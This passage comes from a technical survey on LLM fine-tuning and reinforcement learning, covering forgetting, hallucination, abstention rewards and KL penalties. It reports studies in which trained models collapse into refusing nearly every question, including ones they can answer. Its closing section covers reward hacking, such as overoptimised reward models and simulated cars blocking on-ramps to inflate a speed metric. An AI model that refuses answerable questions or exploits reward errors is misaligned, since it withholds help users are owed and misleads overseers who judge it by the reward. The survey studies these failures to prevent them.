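where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this approximation, up to a constant factor, to translate a penalty on outputs into one on weights. EWC penalises nearly the same expression, but normally keeps only the diagonal of F, one number for each weight. It therefore misses cases where several changes are harmless separately and harmful together. It also computes F once, at the start, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move, whereas self-distillation compares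 the actual outputs at every step.

EWC needs data from the old task to estimate F, but the pretraining data were unavailable. Kaplan and colleagues used a sample of the known facts instead, which further handicapped their version of the method. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

### New names that resemble old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the damage. New facts might use up the model's limited storage. Training on them might teach the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. Or the new facts might interfere with stored facts about similar things.

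To compare these explanations, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both cases. Training on a million name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on places with identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Limited storage cannot explain this difference, because both sets contained the same number of facts. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or with identifiers made little difference, and accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for places with identifiers.

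They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like string with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vector for each kind of name was to its vectors for real cities. The losses after training on 10,000 facts follow the same order as these similarities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss on real places |
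|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Next they measured how far the model's middle-layer vectors for real places moved during training, using one minus the cosine similarity with the original vectors. This drift reached about 5% in the first pass regardless of the type of name. It then rose to about 11% under plain SFT on name-like places, but stayed near 5% with identifiers, and with name-like places under self-distillation. The self-distillation penalty therefore prevented both the extra drift and the forgetting, although this does not show that the drift caused the forgetting.

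Kaplan and colleagues tested the penalty more directly by varying which tokens it covered. When they applied it only to the reference model's 76 most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000, forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3, as it did with the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points. The penalty evidently works by preserving the reference model's probabilities for plausible answers, such as the other countries a place might be in.

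### The associative-memory account

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as a single matrix W. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a vector k(x), called its key, and each answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u(y). The matrix adds up one product for each stored fact:

W = Σ u(answer to x) · k(x)ᵀ, and the score of answer y for subject x is u(y)ᵀ W k(x).

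The model gives the answer with the highest score. One SFT step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, adds η · (u(a) − ū) · k(j)ᵀ to the matrix, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities. For a held-out subject h, the score of answer y then changes by

η · ⟨u(y), u(a) − ū⟩ · ⟨k(j), k(h)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product of two vectors. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If their overlap is 0.7, learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 0.7 times as much as it does for Bergadena. One such push rarely matters, but thousands can lift a wrong country above Italy.

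Adding up many new facts gives an approximate probability of forgetting:

Pr(forget h) ≈ g( m / (η · √(S/d)) ).

Here m is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up before fine-tuning, d is the length of the key vectors, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between h and all the new subjects. The function g decreases as its argument grows, so the model forgets more when the new facts are numerous or similar to old ones, and less when it was initially confident. This fits the finding that "maybe known" facts were forgotten more. It also explains why the squared-distance penalty failed, since the size of the change to W does not depend on the held-out key.

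The formula is less successful at weighing the number of inputs against their similarity. With the cosines in the table, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million identifiers. For 10,000 name-like places, S is at most 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the million identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the 10,000 names caused a loss of 10.3. The account may still be right about interference if interference depends on a narrower kind of overlap than the raw cosine, which also includes whatever all inputs have in common.

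The derivation's assumptions are also idealised, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. It holds the keys fixed, but their measurements showed that the internal vectors moved. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but the experiments assigned up to a million places to the world's countries, so many places shared an answer.

### Learning to guess

Other experiments support the explanation that training teaches a model to answer regardless of its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions learns the single guess that minimises its average loss on them, and then falls back on that guess in response to other unfamiliar questions.

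They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly. In another they were even for familiar questions, but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, one model's predictions approached an even spread over the four options and the other's approached an even split between B and C. (Labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know" likewise taught a model to abstain on them.)

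Kaplan and colleagues think this explanation is hard to reconcile with their identifier experiment, because both kinds of invented name exposed the model to the same number of unknown facts. But identifiers look nothing like place names, so a model could learn to guess a country for any string that begins with "Loc_" without changing how it treats real names. The experiment therefore does not clearly separate interference from a habit of guessing.

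A result from Gekhman and colleagues fits the guessing account better. They kept seven kinds of fact out of training and found that learning unknown facts still lowered accuracy on those seven kinds, by about a third as much as on the kinds in the training set. Learning where an unfamiliar place is could, for example, harm answers about who founded a company. The memory account explains how "Greece" becomes a wrong answer for Milan more readily than it explains how the model names the wrong founder. However, newly learned answers can leak into unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which they became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

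If guessing is part of the problem, Kaplan and colleagues' main measure misses some of it, because a habit of guessing would do the most harm on questions the model could not already answer. A tuned model could keep 91% of its well-known facts and still invent an answer to every unfamiliar question.

### The text on which the penalty acts

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that a penalty on the new facts themselves helped much less. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers drawn from recent biomedical articles or engineering documents. They measured damage as the average fall in score on five tests of instruction following, mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Every setting below gave the added loss a weight of 0.25.

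| Added loss | Fall on general tests | Gain on new-fact questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 points | 15.2 points |
| KL on the new-fact answers | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| KL on text the model generated without a prompt | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Cross-entropy on a dataset's answers to general instructions | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Cross-entropy on the model's own answers to those instructions | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| KL on the model's own answers to those instructions | 2.4 | 15.5 |

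The last two rows are almost equal because ordinary training on the original model's saved answers is a noisier version of the forward KL penalty. Each token in those answers is a sample from the original model's distribution, so the gradient of cross-entropy on that token equals, on average, the gradient of forward KL.

The low score for KL on new-fact answers seems to contradict the result of Kaplan and colleagues, whose penalty also acted on the training text. The results probably differ because half of Kaplan and colleagues' training set consisted of known facts in the same format as the test questions, whereas Shi and colleagues trained on short factual answers and tested tasks such as writing code and letters. Shi and colleagues' penalty on new-fact answers also covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the one on general instructions. Both results agree with Usama and Qadir's finding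 that a penalty protects behaviour on prompts similar to those it acts on.

Much of the damage in Shi and colleagues' experiment was to how the models answered. Typical responses to one instruction test shrank from 190 words to 20, in line with the short training answers. Shi and colleagues scored the multiple-choice test MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the options, and plain SFT lowered the result by only 0.4 points. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer, while Kaplan and colleagues tested whether it could produce one. They acknowledge that some of the facts their models lost may still be stored but harder to recall.

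Other KL penalties have given poor or uneven results. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, applying a reverse KL penalty to the training answers at strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. The weakest penalty had almost no effect on forgetting, and stronger ones sometimes reduced learning without restoring old abilities. Kaplan and colleagues used a penalty at least ten times stronger than any of these, and their reference model had already learned the task format. Either difference could explain their better result. The training data also mattered in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, where the same KL penalty preserved Qwen2.5-3B's mathematical ability after training on news but not after training on biomedical questions.

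Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) use a similar loss for a different purpose in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*. They trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to match the output probabilities of larger models from the same families. They argue that ordinary SFT makes a model overconfident by treating one next token as correct and every other as wrong, and that learning from the larger model's spread of probabilities corrects this. Because the loss pulls the model towards a better one instead of keeping it close to its earlier version, it could in principle remove inherited faults. The gains were small, and they were in how well summaries agreed with the supplied article, not in how well the model remembered facts. On short news summaries, the best setting for each model raised a consistency score by 1.6 to 2.4 points, but for Llama 2, a separate detector of hallucinated passages gave slightly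 worse scores on the same summaries.

### Changing what the model learns

Another way to protect old facts is to stop the model from learning new ones. Training only the attention layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B taught it the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% of the held-out facts. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while the feed-forward layers, which Kaplan and colleagues froze, are thought to store much of the factual knowledge. In the 7B and 8B models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and preventing it required training just one attention matrix in each layer.

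*MixSD* (2026) keeps the new facts but rewrites the training answers to be closer to what the model would have written. It samples each token either from the model with the new fact in its prompt or from the model without it. On Qwen3-8B, plain SFT on invented facts cut the average score on five general tests from 72.2% to 46.1%. With an even mixture of the two sources, the score was 72.4% and the model recalled 97% of the new facts. The protection was weaker on a 1.7B model, whose average fell from 56.5% to 40.3%, compared with 14.3% after plain SFT.

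Developers can also remove unknown facts from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compares several ways of doing this on 3,468 conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection. FLAME, an earlier method, replaces answers to factual questions with the base model's own. UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, which the paper introduces, starts from the base model's answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

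Their other method, Recall Rewrite, tests whether the base model knows each claim. A second model writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. A rewriter then removes the unknown claims, or turns the training answer into a refusal if too little remains. The table shows results for biographies of 500 people written by Qwen3-4B after training on each version of the data. The count of unsupported claims is calculated from the two columns beside it.

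| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, largely because the model refused to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues' main measure is misleading here because it counts a refusal as a perfect answer. Recall Rewrite therefore scores 76.4%, compared with 34.1% for the original data.

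FLAME takes its training answers to factual prompts from the base model itself, so the tuned model should diverge little from it, but the tuned model made at least as many unsupported claims as before. The base model's answers already contained false claims, and training on them preserved those claims.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether unknown claims cause the hallucinations by varying the proportion of known claims among the factual ones, while keeping the numbers of answers and refusals fixed. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. The benefit therefore appeared only when nearly all the unknown claims were removed, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relation. Refusals fell from 214 with only known claims to 13 with half and 4 with none, although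 each training set contained the same 302 refusals. A result from Kang and colleagues may explain this drop. When they trained a model to answer random questions with "I don't know", it abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Refusals probably teach a model the limits of its knowledge only if it already knows the other training answers.

Strict filtering also has drawbacks. Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training only on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy over the whole test set, while training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6%. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to under 5%.

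## Hallucination and abstention in reinforcement learning

In the fine-tuning experiments above, the reference model gave correct answers, and a divergence penalty helped to preserve them. Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that already produces false statements, so the tuned model has to move away from its reference to become more truthful. Whether a penalty helps then depends on how far the model has to move and on how the reward scores answers such as "I don't know".

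### Why calibrated models make errors

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Base models tend to be calibrated in a similar sense. The lower bound on hallucination that Kalai and colleagues proved depends on calibration, because it subtracts a miscalibration term, δ. If |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, δ concerns the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often the training data contain them.

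Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model produces these answers 70% of the time and the data contain them 60% of the time, scaling their probabilities down slightly would reduce the pretraining loss. The slope of the loss with respect to this scaling equals δ, so a model that can make the adjustment will have a small δ once its loss stops falling.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into a formula. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

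s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If s is 20%, the formula guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million. The rule of thumb that errors match s is therefore a statement about very large datasets. *Innovation* (2026) describes a different limit on the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala, one version of which gives no information once the corpus is large compared with the number of unseen statements. A further assumption removes that limit.

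The bound applies only while δ is small. Suppose a base model can give the correct birthday in 80% of questions. In the other 20%, it gives a random date 95% of the time and answers "I don't know" 5% of the time, as in its training data. The table compares this model with a tuned model that always abstains on that 20%.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 18.9% | 0% |
| δ | 0 | 0.19 |
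| Lower bound on the error rate | 18.5% | below zero |
| Average reverse KL from the base model | 0 | 0.60 nats |

The tuned model makes no errors because it no longer matches the training data. Kalai and colleagues likewise conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that a model that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

A penalty for leaving a calibrated base model preserves the model's errors only if the penalty is strong. Always abstaining on unfamiliar questions requires a divergence of 3.0 nats on each one, because the base model abstained one time in 20 and ln 20 is 3.0. If the reward is 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong date, and the model cannot tell which date is right, the optimum under a penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of abstaining by about exp(1/β). The model still guesses 87% of the time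 at β = 1 but abstains 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Most of the abstention experiments below used a β of about 0.001.

A model can also lose calibration without becoming more truthful, because becoming overconfident raises δ without removing any errors. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and contrast such base models with post-trained ones. Most reinforcement learning starts from a post-trained model, so the reference model may already be miscalibrated.

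### Rewarding only correct answers

Much reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Benchmarks usually score models the same way. Nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this reward affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using PPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) subtracted from the reward. They then asked the models unanswerable questions, including word problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also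 declined fewer questions on all three test sets.

To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those problems. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a key fact, and reviewers judged about 87% of a sample to be correct. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after training.

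| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Accuracy on answerable math problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many it could answer, so these figures don't show that the models learned the limits of their knowledge.

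The KL penalty was the same with and without the unanswerable problems, so the difference in the models' behaviour came from the training data. At β = 0.001, the penalty was too weak to have much influence. Eliminating a 30% abstention rate requires a KL divergence of 0.36 nats, which reduces the reward by only 0.00036 points.

Under this reward, however, the formula for the optimum leaves the ratio of abstentions to errors unchanged, so the tuned model should still abstain. On an unanswerable question, where no answer earns a reward of 1, tuning should not change the model's output probabilities.

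Real training departs from this prediction because the formula assumes that training can adjust every answer to every question separately. A model often has no information that separates its right guesses from its wrong ones, so training can only change how often it guesses. Suppose the reference model attempts 90% of questions and gets half of its attempts right. Attempts receive an average reward of 0.5 and abstentions receive 0, so training encourages attempts. If the attempt rate rises to 99% and half of attempts are still right, abstentions fall from 10% to 1% of questions while errors rise from 45% to 49.5%.

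If training can change only a model's willingness to guess, the best model under a KL penalty has exp(0.5/β) times the original odds of attempting a question. At β = 1 it would attempt 94% of questions, and at β = 0.001 practically all of them. The same weights handle unanswerable questions, so the new willingness to guess carries over to them. A strong enough penalty would preserve more abstention but would also limit what the model learns about mathematics.

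### Rewarding answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives 1 to an abstention or an answer that contradicts nothing in a set of retrieved documents, and 0 to an answer with any contradiction. The researchers took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and collected up to ten web pages for each. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them.

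*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues theoretically, in the abstract of its 2026 conference version, that training makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. This follows from the formula for the optimum, because all error-free answers earn the same reward. For the reference model in the earlier worked example (50% correct, 10% abstaining, 40% wrong), a small β now gives 83% correct answers and 17% abstentions, the same five-to-one ratio as in the reference model.

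That guarantee does not cover the length of answers. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with three claims is free of errors 73% of the time, and an answer with 30 claims only 4% of the time. Even at the ideal optimum, a model that started out giving both lengths equally often would therefore give the short answer 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with other training methods on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of false claims in long answers, the share of wrong short answers when the model may abstain, and the AlpacaEval score.

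| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT on the most factual samples | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on more and less factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, share of supported claims (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
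| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which the paper reports as a 39.3% reduction. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly left out false claims.

In short answers, the improvement came from abstaining. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the tuned model abstained on 55% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues made the model answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had left the model's factual knowledge about the same but made it better at abstaining when it was likely to be wrong.

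The strength of the KL penalty affected how the model reduced its errors. Training with β = 0.001 produced very short, uninformative answers, which had few errors but scored worse on AlpacaEval. With β = 0.003, the answers stayed informative. The reward gives a vague answer as much credit as a detailed one, so the penalty was the only part of the objective that favoured detail. It did so because the reference model wrote detailed answers.

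The safe value of β varies, however. The main run on Qwen3-8B, reported in the table, used 0.001 and lost less than a point on AlpacaEval, while the run on Qwen3-4B used 0.003. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which would have limited the damage even without a penalty.

The ideal optimum doesn't explain the difference between β = 0.001 and β = 0.003, because exp(1/β) is extremely large at both values. The difference may come from prompts where all eight sampled answers earn the same reward, since only the penalty then influences GRPO's update. Tripling β triples that influence, which could matter over 2,000 training steps.

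This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to supporting the strong form of the claim about divergence control. The tuned model made far fewer errors than its reference, and the penalty kept it from achieving this in an unhelpful way. But errors also fell under the weaker penalty, so the reduction came from the reward.

### When a model learns to refuse everything

A third scoring rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. A model that maximises its expected score should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 82% for λ = 4.5. Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use such a rule and state the threshold in the question.

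*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that training with this rule can instead produce a model that refuses almost everything. Suppose that when the model answers, it is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 20% of the time on the hard half. With λ = 4.5, the average reward is 0.45 for answering an easy question and −3.4 for answering a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy questions, for an average reward of 0.225 per question.

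A model that starts by answering 88% of both kinds of question earns an average reward of −1.30 per question. The hard questions dominate the early updates, and if the model decides whether to answer both kinds through largely shared internal processing, it becomes less willing to answer either. Refusing everything raises the average reward to 0, so the training curve appears to show steady improvement.

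Let a be the probability of answering a question, and let v be its log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), with starting value v₀. If answering earns m on average, the slopes of the two parts of the objective with respect to v are

reward: a(1 − a) · m, and penalty: −β · a(1 − a) · (v − v₀).

Both slopes contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.106 when the model answers 88% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. Once the model refuses nearly everything, the reward for answering easy questions and the penalty both have about a thousand times less effect on training than at the start, so the model stays near total refusal for a long time.

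The common factor explains why recovery is slow, but it does not explain why the penalty fails to prevent the collapse, because it cancels when the two slopes are compared. A simpler reason is that the penalty for total refusal is small. Going from answering 88% of questions to answering none produces a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or 2.1 nats. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.002 reward points, compared with a gain of 1.30. In a model that Che and colleagues based on published benchmark results, total refusal is better than the starting point for any β below about 0.12, and they put typical values at 0.001 to 0.05.

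The proof requires that answering every question loses points on average, that the questions share a limited internal signal about whether to answer, and that the model can choose to abstain during training. If the model could adjust its decision on each question separately, it would approach the right threshold as β shrank.

Forward KL would behave differently because its penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero. But it guarantees only a minimum answer rate proportional to β, which is about 0.06% in the example above with β = 0.001. Many GRPO programs already produce a forward KL gradient on average through the K3 estimator. Nearly all of that gradient comes from the rare samples in which the model answers, so most updates would contain none of it once the model had collapsed.

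Che and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on general-knowledge questions, where the model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. They built the training set so that answering every question would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the median stayed at 100%, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones.

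The collapse can reverse. In one run with a 7B model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then rose to a median of 100% and a mean of 65%. All these experiments used one family of models, short questions and a fixed place to refuse, so a model that refuses in its own words might behave differently.

The proposed repair is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1, and it earns

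α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. The squared term, called a Brier score, is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer discards answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

The weight α has to be greater than 1, because the Brier score alone can reward a model for getting worse. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence scores 0.91. With α = 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher.

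With α = 2, accuracy on the 1.5B model rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Che and colleagues used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state. They did not test confidence that the model states in words, which is what most users would see.

### Adapting the reward to the question

Depending on the scoring rule, models trained with the same weak penalty can end up at opposite extremes. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, using GRPO with β = 0.001 throughout. The binary reward in the table gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the three-level reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

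| Model and reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-level | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Binary | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Three-level | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention in both models, but its effect on errors differed. Llama had rarely abstained, and it gained enough correct answers to make fewer errors than before. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and after training it answered many of those incorrectly.

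The three-level reward caused the opposite problem. In one setting, with 64 questions per update, the model abstained on every question and then stopped learning, because all the responses in each group earned the same reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the abstaining to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, in which abstaining always earns an above-average reward. The result also fits Che and colleagues' first condition, because before training Llama was right on 41% of the questions it attempted, below the 50% at which answering and abstaining earn the same reward on average.

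*KARL* samples eight answers to each question and bases the reward on whether any of them is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1 and everything else earns −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and errors earn −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the binary reward to keep the model from settling into abstaining too early. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not reverse this because the model produced no abstentions to reward.

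Eight samples give only a rough test of what a model knows. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time has a 57% chance of counting as answerable, and the reward then favors guessing, even though the guess is usually wrong. With four samples, the chance falls to 34%, and Gao and colleagues found that the model abstained on 57% of questions instead of 41%.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a graded reward. It uses the sampled answers to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on a question is below 50%, and the reward for abstaining rises with that probability. Abstaining earns +0.44 when one of six sampled answers is correct and −0.44 when five are. The method also penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones, and it keeps a KL penalty. Across two models and three question sets, it reduced the average gap between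 confidence and accuracy by 31%.

GRPO can also weaken the intended penalty for errors, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are abstentions and six are wrong answers, the abstentions get a score of +1.73 and the errors −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this makes every penalty equivalent to λ = 1. A model trained with λ = 4.5 then learns to answer questions on which it has a 60% chance of being right, although the rule was meant to require 82%.

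He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, identify the same problem and remove the division by the standard deviation. They state the required accuracy in each prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. As training proceeds, they scale down the rewards for the highest targets so that a few large penalties do not dominate. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the stated target from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the remaining answers from about 68% to 81%, still about 9 points below the target.

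## Reward hacking under a divergence penalty

In most of the abstention experiments, the reward correctly identified right and wrong answers. Nobody can check summaries or advice that way, so developers train on an imperfect substitute, usually a reward model. The tuned model can then score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers originally added the KL penalty partly to limit this.

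### Why a reward is more reliable near the reference model

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of sampled answers, which normally come from the reference model or a similar model. This training corrects the reward model's errors on answers the reference model often gives, but not on those it almost never gives.

Handwritten rewards have the same weakness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while everyone drives normally, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the designers had not learned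 from normal traffic that average speed could rise while journeys got longer.

Optimisation also favours overrated answers. Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this result and point out that, under these assumptions, expected quality rises whenever the reward does. In their experiments, quality did not always rise with the reward.

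### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring true quality throughout training would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score as the GPT-3 model moved away from its starting point.

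The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the reverse KL and the starting score set to zero, these formulas fit the gold scores:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d), and reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score falls back to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. For example, if reinforcement learning reached its best gold score at 10 nats, the score would return to its starting level at about 74 nats under the second formula.

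The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so models could move further before quality fell. More comparison data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law relating the effect to the amount of data. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

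None of those runs used a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at several strengths, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, an effect the researchers compare to early stopping. Choosing a penalty strength, like choosing when to stop, therefore requires some measure of true quality.

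The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO already limits how far each update moves the model from its previous version, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, though they could not explain why.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

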